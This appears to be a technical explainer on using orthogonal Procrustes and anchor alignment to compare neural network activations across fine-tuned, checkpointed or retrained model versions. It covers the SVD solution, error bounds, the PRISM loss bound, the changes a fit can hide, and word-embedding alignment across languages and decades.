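# Procrustes and anchor alignment of neural network representations across model versions, and whether it can detect unintended changes after fine-tuning

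## How a fitted rotation puts two model versions in the same coordinates

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment compares two sets of vectors that describe the same objects in different coordinates. It finds the rotation that brings the first set as close as possible to the second. The remaining distance measures how much the two sets differ apart from their orientation. Psychometricians developed the method in the 1960s to compare the results of factor analyses. Biologists use it to compare the shapes of bones, and over the past decade machine-learning researchers have used it to compare neural networks.

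Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot to answer questions about tax. Tests will show whether its tax answers improved, but they won't show whether the training also changed how the model represents, say, a request for help with fraud, unless somebody thought to test that. Comparing the network's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning might reveal such a change. But two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates, like two maps of one town with different directions at the top, and then comparing the vectors number by number finds differences everywhere. Procrustes alignment rotates one version's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible and treats the remaining mismatch as change. This can detect unintended changes only if a rotation roughly describes how the two versions' coordinates are related, and if the remaining mismatch separates unintended changes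 from intended ones.

### Activations and training runs

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, multiplies it by matrices of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one input. It may hold 512 numbers in a small language model and many thousands in a large one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and researchers often record activations there.

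Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures error on the training data. The seed determines a run's random starting weights and data order, so the same recipe with another seed yields a different network. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run. Public collections make it easy to study different seeds and checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of small open language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses checkpoints from this collection at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128,000.

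Fine-tuning continues training a network on new, usually narrower data, and may change all its weights. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small low-rank addition to them.

### Why the coordinates are free to turn

The argument is cleanest for embedding models, which turn each word, film or document into a single vector so that similar things lie close together. As Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, point out, the losses for such models usually depend only on distances or dot products between vectors. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.) Write the vectors as rows, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix, one for which QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I. Multiplying both x and y by Q gives

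(xQ)(yQ)ᵀ = xQQᵀyᵀ = xyᵀ,

so every dot product stays as it was. Lengths and angles follow from dot products, so they stay too, and so does the loss. Nothing in training favours one orientation over another. The embedding space therefore takes a random orientation on every run, as *Word Embeddings* (2020) puts it, while the cosine similarity between two words (their dot product divided by their lengths) is unaffected. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) treats two embeddings that differ only by a rotation as essentially identical.

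Some training losses leave the coordinates free to change by more than a rotation. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec and GloVe train two tables at once, one with a vector for each word and one with a vector for each context in which words appear, and the loss depends only on products between the tables. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that the word table can therefore be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing the loss, as long as the context table is multiplied by the inverse to compensate. This can change the angles between word vectors. Constraining the word table, or penalising the size of both tables, reduces this freedom to rotations.

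The general case for fitting a rotation rests on how training begins. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, observe that random Gaussian starting weights favour no direction, so applying a fixed rotation to the activations leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged. The same is not true of an arbitrary linear map. In a transformer, the symmetry also appears in the weights. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the model's outputs if every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds output to it is rotated to compensate. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, lists this among the symmetries of a small transformer, provided that the per-coordinate gains of the normalisation step are first folded into the neighbouring weights. Within a layer, a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers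 to zero, acts on each coordinate separately, so the neurons can be reordered or rescaled but not mixed. A rotation is therefore a better first guess for the residual stream than for the neurons within a layer.

This shows that a rotated copy of a good network is equally good, but we need experiments to find out whether two training runs produce rotated copies of the same network.

### The Procrustes problem and its solution

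Take n inputs and run each of them through both versions, recording the activation at the same layer. These inputs are the anchors, and the two vectors that belong to one anchor count as a matching pair. Stack the old version's vectors as the rows of a matrix X and the new version's as the rows of Y. Each matrix has n rows and d columns, where d is the width of the layer. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix Q that minimises

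‖XQ − Y‖ subject to QᵀQ = I,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ).

The first two terms don't depend on Q, because a rotation doesn't change lengths. The best-fitting rotation is therefore the one that maximizes the trace, tr(YᵀXQ). The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and here it equals the sum of the dot products between each rotated old vector and the matching new vector.

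The tool for this is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product of an orthogonal matrix, a diagonal matrix with no negative entries, and another orthogonal matrix. Apply it to XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, and call the diagonal entries of Σ σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_d. Then YᵀX = VΣUᵀ. A trace doesn't change when one moves the last factor of a product to the front, or the first to the end, so

tr(YᵀXQ) = tr(VΣUᵀQ) = tr(ΣUᵀQV) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + … + σ_d z_dd,

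where Z stands for UᵀQV. As a product of orthogonal matrices, Z is itself orthogonal, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry of Z equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and gives

Q = UVᵀ.

Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966, deriving it with Lagrange multipliers. Crosilla repeats that derivation in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, and Kornblith and colleagues give a version that uses the trace. It can be computed without iteration or tuning. The remaining squared distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + … + σ_d). Authors who store vectors as columns, such as Maystre and colleagues, write QX instead of XQ and decompose YXᵀ, which gives the same solution transposed.

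The fit is restricted to a rotation because an unrestricted linear map, which never fits worse, can fit too well. If the layer is at least as wide as the number of anchors, and the anchors' vectors in the first model are linearly independent, some linear map carries them exactly onto any second set of vectors. Kornblith and colleagues prove a matching result for similarity scores, showing that a score that ignores all invertible linear maps can't tell such representations apart. A rotation preserves distances, so if the distances between inputs change from one version to the next, the fit leaves a remainder. A rotation can still conceal other changes.

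### Centring, scale, reflections and unequal widths

Researchers usually centre both matrices before fitting, subtracting from each column its average over the anchors. Otherwise a shift shared by all inputs would affect the fitted rotation. Schönemann and Carroll extended the method in 1970 to allow such a shift and a single scale factor. In Crosilla's account, one centres both sets, fits the rotation, and then computes the scale factor as (σ₁ + … + σ_d)/‖X‖². This order works because the best rotation doesn't depend on the scale.

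With a free scale factor, though, fitting X to Y leaves a different remainder from fitting Y to X. A common remedy is to divide each centred matrix by its own norm before the fit. The remainder then serves as a distance. Its square is 2 − 2(σ₁ + … + σ_d), so it ranges from 0, for sets that match exactly after rotation, to √2, for sets with no linear correlation between them. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measures change with this distance. *PEFT-Arena* (2026), which compares base models with fine-tuned ones, centres the activations without rescaling them, then divides the remainder by the norm of the base model's activations. If fine-tuning only made every activation 10% longer, Billa's distance would be 0 and the one in *PEFT-Arena* would be 0.1. Both would miss a constant vector added to every activation, because centring removes it, so such a shift has to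 be reported separately.

Ten Berge (2006) notes in *The Rigid Orthogonal Procrustes Rotation Problem* that the matrix UVᵀ may include a reflection. Some applications can't allow this, such as comparing molecules, because a molecule can differ from its mirror image. Reversing the sign of the singular direction with the smallest singular value removes the reflection. This is seldom necessary for neural networks, because reflections preserve dot products just as rotations do. Researchers in this field tend to call the fitted map a rotation either way.

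Successive versions of one model mostly have the same width, so unequal widths matter less for them. When widths do differ, direct alignment is impossible, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) states. The usual fix is to append zeros to the shorter vectors, which doesn't change their dot products. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) centres the representations, pads them, scales them to unit norm, and then rotates them. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses a rectangular matrix with orthonormal rows, which maps the narrower space into the wider one while preserving its distances and angles.

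### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates and there are two anchors. The old version places them at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new version places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). X is then the identity matrix, so XᵀY = Y. Since Y is already orthogonal, the solution is Q = Y. This is an anticlockwise quarter turn, which sends any point (a, b) to (−b, a). It moves both anchors from their old positions exactly to their new ones, so the fitting error is zero.

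Suppose a third input is a held-out anchor, meaning it was not used to fit the rotation. The old version places it at (1, 1), so a quarter turn alone would move it to (−1, 1). The new version places it at (−1, 0.2). The measured change is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, 0.8. Comparing (1, 1) with (−1, 0.2) directly, without alignment, gives 2.15, mostly because of the turn. The same direct comparison gives 1.41 for each of the first two anchors, though neither has moved relative to the other.

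It matters that the third input stayed out of the fit. Include it, and the best rotation becomes about 104° instead of 90°, because the fit now bends to accommodate the odd one out. The measured change for the third input drops from 0.8 to 0.57, and each of the first two anchors acquires a spurious change of 0.24. The fit has spread one input's movement over all three. (The example skips centring. With only two anchors, centring would leave a single direction to align, and a reflection would fit as well as the quarter turn.)

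### The procedure for two versions

In practice the comparison runs as follows.

1. Choose the anchors and set some of them aside. They should include the kinds of input whose treatment matters, since a change on inputs that no anchor resembles may leave no trace. Fewer anchors than coordinates leave part of the rotation undetermined.
2. Run every anchor through both versions and record activations at the same layer and the same place in the text. A language model computes one vector for every token, so this takes a decision. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses the last position of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer; Billa averages over all tokens.
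3. Centre the fitting anchors, scale them if the chosen convention requires it, decompose XᵀY and set Q = UVᵀ.
4. Apply the same centring, scaling and rotation to the held-out anchors, without recomputing any of them.
5. Measure how far each held-out anchor lands from its partner in the new version, and compare that with the typical size of the activations.

The number of anchors varies widely between studies. Maystre and colleagues fitted rotations between text-embedding models on 10,000 sampled documents and found that gains in search quality levelled off at around that number. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of how Sinhala words changed meaning over six centuries, used 210 anchor words. Billa used 290 inputs on models whose layers have at least 768 coordinates, and measured the remaining distance on the same inputs used to fit the rotation. The absolute distances are therefore probably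 too small, though comparisons between layers of one model should be less affected.

Two other numbers help interpret the result. *PEFT-Arena* keeps the raw difference without alignment as a control, and *Dynamics of Meaning* reports the size of the rotation, ‖Q − I‖, beside the remainder. The square of this size equals 2d − 2 tr(Q). A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so its size is near √(2d). If the two versions already share their coordinates, the size should be close to zero.

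The step from "did not align" to "changed" needs an assumption: that most of the anchors stayed put relative to one another. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) made it explicit for words. If most words keep their meaning from one period to the next, then a word that the fitted map fails to align may have shifted. That work fitted general linear maps. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, used the Procrustes rotation and took each word's displacement after alignment as the measure of its change. Replace words with prompts, and decades with model versions, and the reasoning is the same. The assumption is harder to check for prompts, since no dictionary records what a network's activation for a prompt used to mean. (One can also use anchors with no rotation at all, by describing every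 input through its similarity to each of them.)

### Three kinds of successor

"The next version" of a model can mean three different things, and the coordinates start out differently in each.

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its parent, so any later difference between them comes from fine-tuning. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) checks this starting point and reports a LoRA result only if, before the first training step, the model with LoRA added has activations within 10⁻⁴ of the base model's at every layer. Because the two models start in the same coordinates, some researchers skip alignment. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) paused training after every 400 samples and used cosine similarity to compare the model's activations directly with the base model's on 100 held-out examples per task. Fitting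 a rotation is therefore optional for a fine-tuned model, and if fine-tuning itself rotated some directions, the fit will treat that as a difference in coordinates and remove it from the measured change.

A later checkpoint of the same run also inherits its coordinates, but long training can rotate them substantially. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia model with 512 coordinates, which span nearly the whole run, and found a rotation of size 16.81. By the formula above, the cosine between a coordinate direction and its rotated image averages about 0.72, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 44°. This average weights all directions equally, including any that the activations hardly use, so it may overstate the drift that matters.

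A network retrained from new starting weights shares only the recipe, and perhaps the data, with the old version. McCann's fitted rotations between different seeds of the same Pythia model had an average size of 31.99, where random rotations would give 32.00. One seed's coordinates therefore can't be inferred from another's, and comparing them without alignment is meaningless. Whether two versions share coordinates depends on where the weights started, whatever the developers call the update. A model "retrained" on new data but initialised with the old version's weights, a practice known as a warm start, inherits that version's coordinates just as a fine-tuned model does.

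## What the mathematics guarantees and what the fit can hide

Rotating a network's representations doesn't change the dot products between them. Conversely, if two sets of vectors have the same dot products, some rotation maps one set exactly onto the other. The dot products of two real versions match only roughly, so this result is useful only if small differences in dot products guarantee that some rotation nearly aligns the two sets. Maystre and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining alignment error in terms of those differences.

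### The theorem

Keep the inputs as rows, so that XXᵀ is the table of all dot products between the old version's vectors and YYᵀ is the same table for the new version. Suppose the two tables differ by at most ε in Frobenius norm:

‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖ ≤ ε.

Then some rotation Q satisfies

‖XQ − Y‖ ≤ (2d)^(1/4) · √ε.

The theorem holds however the two networks were trained, and the data need not be centred. The square root appears in the bound because a dot product multiplies coordinates in pairs. If the activations have size 0.1 along some direction, that direction contributes only about 0.01 to the dot products. A change confined to that direction therefore barely alters the table of dot products, and the bound has to allow for it.

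The proof begins by putting both versions in a form that doesn't depend on their coordinates. Let |X| be the square root of the table XXᵀ, meaning the symmetric n × n matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is XXᵀ, and define |Y| in the same way. An inequality that Powers and Størmer found in 1970, and that Kittaneh later extended, gives

‖ |X| − |Y| ‖₄² ≤ ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖₄ is the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. The Frobenius norm uses squares in place of fourth powers. Since |X| and |Y| each have rank at most d, their difference has at most 2d nonzero singular values, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

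‖ |X| − |Y| ‖² ≤ √(2d) · ε.

The last step returns from n × n matrices to the original d coordinates. Maystre and colleagues show that some rotation moves |X| no farther from |Y| and leaves a difference of rank at most d. One can therefore rotate the whole difference into d coordinates and drop the others. The remaining vectors have the same dot products as X and Y, so they are rotated copies of X and Y, and taking the square root gives the theorem.

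A small example shows that the bound can't be improved without assuming more about the data. Take one coordinate and two inputs. The old version places both inputs at a, and the new version places them at a and −a. The tables differ in two entries, by 2a² each, so ε = 2√2·a². The only orthogonal maps in one dimension are the identity and the sign flip. Under either map, one input ends up 2a from its position in the other version, which is exactly 2^(1/4)·√ε. Repeating the construction on each of d axes, with 2d inputs, gives equality at any width.

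Earlier bounds assumed more. *Low-rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Procrustes Flow* (Tu, Boczar and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the two matrices are already close relative to the smallest singular value. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier, 2018) shows that the remainder is at most (1 + √2)·ε/σ if ε ≤ σ²/2, where σ is the smallest singular value of X. *The generalized orthogonal Procrustes problem in the high noise regime* (Pumir, Singer and Boumal, 2019) tightens this bound to about ε/(√2·σ) for small ε.

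These bounds shrink in proportion to ε, which is faster than √ε. Where its condition holds, the bound of Arias-Castro and colleagues is the tighter one for every layer with five or more coordinates. But for unit vectors at width 512, the condition fails once the dot products differ by more than about 0.001, even if the vectors fill all directions evenly. It fails sooner if the activations have almost no component in some direction, because σ is then close to zero. Arias-Castro and colleagues conjectured that one kind of bound changes smoothly into the other as σ approaches zero, and the new theorem settles the conjecture.

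### What the guarantee is worth in a wide network

Dividing by the number of inputs makes the theorem easier to read. If the root-mean-square difference between corresponding dot products is δ, then ε = nδ, and the average squared distance between an aligned old vector and its new partner is at most

√(2d) · δ.

At d = 512 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.32. For unit vectors, a squared distance of 0.32 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.84, so the two versions would be clearly similar but far from interchangeable. At d = 4,096, the limit rises to 0.91, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.55.

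A δ of 0.01 is less small than it sounds, because dot products between unrelated vectors are small too. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, so two unrelated sets of such vectors would give δ ≈ √(2/d). For that δ, the formula gives 2, the squared distance between perpendicular unit vectors, so the guarantee is empty. This happens at δ = 0.0625 for width 512 and at δ = 0.022 for width 4,096. The wider the network, the more closely its dot products must match for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

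This bound describes the worst case. The proof uses the width d only to limit the rank, so if both versions' activations span just 50 directions, 50 replaces d and the limit at δ = 0.01 falls to 0.10. When Maystre and colleagues compared text-embedding models, the distances they measured were well below the bound. The theorem explains why a rotation can work, but one has to measure whether it does for a given pair of versions, either by fitting the rotation or by comparing distances between inputs directly. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) uses the second method to detect drift.

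### Changes that leave the distance small

A Procrustes distance near zero means that the dot products between the centred anchors have hardly changed on average. A serious change can leave the distance near zero in several ways.

The fit can hide a change that is itself a rotation. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) notes that the distance between a network and any rotated copy of it is zero. Suppose fine-tuning swaps two perpendicular directions, so that the network now writes along one what it used to write along the other. The fit undoes the swap, so the measured change is zero. But the swap can still break a probe, which is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. In the two-anchor example from the previous section, a probe that reads the first coordinate scores the first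 anchor 1 in the old version and 0 in the new one, although the Procrustes distance is zero.

The network's later layers depend on fixed directions in the activations. When fine-tuning rotates the activations, the outputs stay the same if the later layers' weights rotate with them, but may change drastically otherwise. The Procrustes distance at a single layer is identical in both cases. Comparing the activations without aligning them first reveals the rotation, but only if the new version inherited the old one's coordinates.

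Centring hides a shift that all inputs share. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector b to the activations of a share p of the anchors. Centring subtracts pb from every anchor, so before any rotation the average squared difference is

p(1 − p) · ‖b‖².

This is largest when half of the anchors shift and zero when all of them do. A shift shared by all anchors can still matter a great deal. It moves a linear probe's score by the same amount on every input, which may push harmless inputs over the probe's threshold. Researchers also use such shifts to steer language models, by adding one vector to their activations. The distance between the two versions' average activations after rotation measures the shift.

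By the same formula, a rare change with p = 0.01 gives an average squared difference of only about a hundredth of ‖b‖². Suppose the activations are unit vectors and an update moves every anchor by a harmless squared distance of 0.05. If 1% of the anchors instead land somewhere unrelated, at a squared distance of 2, the average rises only to 0.07, which a slightly longer harmless fine-tuning run might also produce. Looking at the largest individual distances, or averaging separately over each kind of input, helps, but only if the affected inputs are among the anchors. With 290 randomly chosen anchors, the number Billa used, the chance of missing a kind of input that makes up 1% of the traffic is about 5%. For one that makes up 0.1%, it is about 75%.

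### Too few anchors

A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 free parameters. After centring, n anchors span at most n − 1 directions, and the fit can map the remaining directions to each other in any way. With 1,000 anchors at this width, at least 4.79 million parameters stay undetermined. This happens because some singular values of XᵀY are zero, which makes the corresponding columns of U and V, and therefore part of Q = UVᵀ, arbitrary. Adding anchors doesn't help if their activations all lie in the same few directions. Inputs similar to the anchors are unaffected, but a new kind of input may have activations in the undetermined directions.

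This distorts the measured distance in both directions. The distance is too small on the anchors used for the fit, because the rotation also fits chance features of that sample. In the extreme case, with far fewer anchors than coordinates, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can map one set of them almost exactly onto an unrelated set. The distance tends to be too large on held-out anchors, because the arbitrary part of Q turns some of each vector in a meaningless direction.

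Pospisil and colleagues worked out how quickly the underestimate shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Their upper bound on the error implies that a network twice as wide needs about four times as many inputs for the same accuracy. They also constructed a case in which it needs only twice as many, so the true requirement may grow more slowly with width than the bound implies. In both results, halving the error takes four times as many inputs. The bias is largest when the two representations are far apart, so a small sample understates large changes the most. Their alternative estimator reduces this bias, but its results vary more from sample to sample.

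### When a changed input is among the anchors

The fit can also go wrong with plenty of anchors if some of them have changed. In the two-anchor example, adding the changed third input to the anchors moved the fitted angle from 90° to about 104°. The best angle θ maximises A cos θ + B sin θ, where A is the sum of x·y over the anchors, B is the sum of x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, and x and y are an anchor's old and new vectors. The unchanged anchors contribute 0 to A and 1 to B each, and the changed input contributes −0.8 and 1.2, so A = −0.8 and B = 3.2, which gives about 104°. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so reducing the changed input's large error lowers the total squared distance from 0.64 to 0.44, even though it adds small errors to the unchanged anchors.

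| Fit | Angle | Apparent change of each unchanged anchor | Apparent change of the changed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed input held out | 90° | 0 | 0.80 |
| All three anchors, squared distances | 104° | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 100 unchanged anchors and the changed one, squared distances | 90.5° | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| All three anchors, plain distances | 90° | 0 | 0.80 |

In the third row, all the unchanged anchors are unit vectors that made the same quarter turn. A single changed anchor among a hundred has little effect on the fit. But if a third of the anchors change in the same way, the fitted rotation becomes 104° however many anchors there are. The effect depends on the share of changed anchors, and collecting more of the same mixture doesn't reduce that share.

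Biologists who compare bones and faces call this the Pinocchio effect. *Dysmorphometrics* (Claes, Daniels and colleagues, 2012) compared a model of Pinocchio's face before and after the tip of his nose grew by 30 mm. The ordinary least-squares fit spread the difference over the rest of the face. *Leaf Morphology, Taxonomy and Geometric Morphometrics*, a guide for beginners, warns that positions after a Procrustes fit can't show which landmark changed. The data contain only relative positions, so even in the two-anchor example, attributing the change to the third input requires assuming that most anchors didn't move.

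### Held-out anchors, robust fits and stable anchors

Holding a changed input out of the fit doesn't help if other changed inputs remain among the fitting anchors, as they will after a random split. In *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons*, Yehezkel Lubin, Goldberger and Goldberg (2019) rotated English word vectors by a known amount, corrupted some of the 5,000 pairs used for the fit, and measured the error on 1,500 clean held-out pairs. The error grew with the share of corrupted pairs.

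A robust fit limits the influence of any single anchor. The fit in the table's last row minimises the sum of the distances instead of the sum of their squares, and it recovers the quarter turn exactly. Turning away from 90° would add more distance at the two unchanged anchors than it would remove at the changed one. In a two-dimensional test in *Procrustes Problems on Random Matrices* (2025), outliers caused the ordinary fit to misplace the unaffected points by about 0.01, while a robust fit recovered them to machine precision. The simple formula for Q does not apply to a robust fit, so a computer has to search for the solution. *A modified Riemannian Levenberg-Marquardt Algorithm for robust or constraint optimization on manifolds* (2026) notes that such a search may end at a rotation that is only locally the best.

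Yehezkel Lubin and colleagues developed an algorithm that keeps the formula. It fits an ordinary rotation to all pairs, labels each pair as aligned or noise according to how well the rotation fits it, refits on the aligned pairs alone, and repeats. The algorithm recovered the rotation perfectly on their simulated data.

One can also try to choose anchors that are unlikely to have changed. In *Fake it Till You Make it*, Gruppi, Adalı and Chen (2021) do this for words. They create artificial examples of change by moving some words' vectors towards those of other words, train a small classifier to tell these altered words from stable ones, refit the rotation on the words it labels stable, and repeat. Their example compares English texts from 1810–1860 and 1946–2010, between which "bit" acquired its computing sense and "bag" kept its meaning. After an alignment on all shared words, the cosine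 distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the two periods was 0.40 for "bit" and 0.41 for "bag", so the unchanged word appeared to have changed slightly more. With the selected anchors, the distance was 0.61 for "bit" and 0.01 for "bag".

Robust fits and anchor selection both rely on most anchors staying unchanged. If fine-tuning moves most of the anchors together, a robust fit will align to those anchors, and the unchanged minority will appear to have changed. When the anchors are prompts, the best safeguard is probably to choose them from topics far from the fine-tuning data, though an unintended change may well reach those topics too.

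### From distance to loss: PRISM

Even a perfectly measured distance has no obvious meaning for what a model does. Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, connect the two at the network's last layer. There a matrix called the head turns each activation into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the model's predictions. PRISM bounds how much the average loss can differ between a base model and a variant of it, such as a fine-tuned or quantized copy. (Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits.)

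Let X hold the base model's final activations and Y the variant's, one row per token, and let W be any rotation from the variant's coordinates to the base model's. Write r and s for the root-mean-square lengths of the activations in X and Y. Rearranging the expansion that gives the Procrustes solution splits the average squared remainder exactly into two parts:

‖X − YW‖² / n = (r − s)² + 2rs(1 − Ω), where Ω = tr(XᵀYW) / (‖X‖·‖Y‖).

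The first part is the difference in scale. The second is the difference in shape, which is zero when the two sets match apart from their size.

To get from here to the loss, imagine a hybrid model that feeds the variant's rotated activations into the base model's head. Going from the base model to the hybrid changes only the activations. This can change the loss on a token by at most K times the distance its activation moved, where K is the largest distance between two tokens' vectors in the head (2.61 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). Going from the hybrid to the variant changes only the head, and the loss changes by at most √2 times the resulting difference in scores. Adding the two steps gives

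|difference in average loss| ≤ K·√[(r − s)² + 2rs(1 − Ω)] + √2·(head term),

where the head term is the root-mean-square difference between the scores that the two heads give the variant's activations, once W has put the heads in the same coordinates.

The head term detects a change that the Procrustes distance misses. If the final activations rotate but the head doesn't change, the best-fitting W reduces the shape term to zero, but the head term becomes large. In most of their experiments, Lin and Sun set W to the identity rather than fitting a rotation, because quantized and LoRA variants inherit the base model's coordinates. The head term is then zero whenever the head is unchanged, and a rotation of the activations counts as a change in shape. They don't centre the activations either, so a shift common to all inputs also counts as a change in shape.

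The bound is very loose. For Llama-3.1-8B quantized to roughly two bits per weight, it allowed the loss on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, to change by up to 267.7, but the measured change was 0.366. Lin and Sun give two reasons. The bound assumes the worst possible sensitivity for every token, although the loss hardly changes on tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly. It also adds up the absolute changes, although increases on some tokens cancel decreases on others.

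PRISM does better at ranking variants. Lin and Sun tested quantized variants of two models on five benchmarks, and the rank correlation between the bound and the measured change in loss averaged 0.875. For checkpoints of LoRA fine-tuning, it averaged 0.831. But CKA, an older score that compares the patterns of similarity between inputs in two networks, ranked the quantized variants just as well. The bound's clearest advantage was on small samples. With eight text sequences per benchmark, a version that uses the Procrustes rotation had a correlation of 0.932 with the ranking by measured loss on 512 sequences, compared with 0.795 for the loss measured on the same eight sequences.

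Lin and Sun also used the shape term during training, as a penalty on changes in shape while they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The penalty cut the average unwanted change in loss on five other benchmarks from 0.843 to 0.681, while replaying reference data, a standard remedy for forgetting, cut it to 0.764. In settings where the shape had already changed little, the penalty altered the result by less than 10% in either direction. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation would be that changes in shape contribute to unwanted changes in loss, but Lin and Sun measured shape in the inherited coordinates, without fitting a rotation.

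A bound close to zero would guarantee that the average loss on the reference texts had hardly changed. On MMLU, the smallest bound for any quantized variant of Llama-3.1-8B was about 23, even though that variant's loss changed by only 0.0002. A large bound does not show whether the loss changed much, and only measurement can establish how often it is a false alarm. The loss measures how much probability the model gives to the correct continuation of a supplied text. It does not directly measure what the model writes when it continues its own text. Even an average change of 0.01 could come from a change of 1 on one token in a hundred. Lin and Sun recommend PRISM for deciding which variants to test first and write that it "is not a substitute for evaluation".

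## Word embeddings: tests across languages and decades

A Procrustes distance is easiest to judge when the right answer is already known, and word embeddings offer two such cases. Researchers can use a bilingual dictionary, which lists corresponding words, to check whether a rotation maps one independently trained space onto another. They can use historical dictionaries, which record which words changed meaning and roughly when, to check whether the distance remaining after alignment identifies real changes.

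### From a free linear map to a rotation

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word embeddings separately on English and Spanish text and noticed that words for numbers and animals formed similar patterns in both. They took the 5,000 most frequent English words, got Spanish translations from Google Translate, and fitted a linear map that minimised the squared distance between each mapped English vector and its Spanish partner. They translated a new word by mapping its vector and choosing the Spanish word with the highest cosine similarity. On the next 1,000 most frequent words, the first choice was correct 33% of the time, and the first five choices included the correct word 51% of the time. Matching words by spelling alone got 13% right at the first attempt. Training on several billion words of news raised the map's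 scores to 53% and 75%. The paper's headline figure of almost 90% covers only the 54% of test words whose mapped vectors were closest to a Spanish word's vector. All these scores are somewhat too low, because a synonym of the listed translation counted as an error.

Mikolov and colleagues described the relation between the two spaces as a rotation and scaling, but their map could also stretch and shear. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, objected that the method trained vectors with dot products, fitted the map with squared distances and compared words by cosine similarity. They gave all word vectors length 1 during training, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine, and required the map to be orthogonal so that the lengths stayed at 1. With 300 coordinates in each language, the share of correct first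 choices rose from 30.4% with the unconstrained map to 39.0% with the orthogonal one. The gap was wider at 700 coordinates, where the unconstrained map fell to 20.7% and the orthogonal map reached 41.0%. The unconstrained map probably overfitted, since it had more parameters to fit from the same 5,400 training pairs.

That comparison changed the embeddings and the map together. In *Learning principled bilingual mappings of word embeddings while preserving monolingual invariance*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2016) separated the two effects by using one fixed set of English and Italian embeddings, with 5,000 word pairs for fitting and 1,500 for testing.

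| Preparation of the vectors | Free linear map | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Scaled to length 1 | 33.8% | 36.9% |
| Scaled to length 1, then centred | 38.5% | 39.3% |

Without scaling or centring, the rotation translated about 27 more of the 1,500 words correctly than the free map did. With both, its lead shrank to about 12 words, so centring mattered more than the choice of map. The rotation's advantage was clearer within English. On analogy questions such as "which word is to *small* as *biggest* is to *big*?", the original embeddings scored 76.7%. The free map lowered this to 73.8% because it distorted the distances between English words, while the rotation left it unchanged. The rotation translated at least as accurately as the free map with about half as many free parameters, which is decent evidence that stretching and shearing were not an important part of the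 relation between these two spaces.

Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, offered a theoretical reason for making the map orthogonal. Let W map English vectors into the Italian space. If the similarity between an English word and an Italian word should be the same whichever one is mapped, the map from Italian back to English must be Wᵀ. If mapping an English vector into the Italian space and back should also recover the original vector, then WᵀW = I, so W is orthogonal. These consistency requirements don't establish whether an orthogonal map fits any two real languages.

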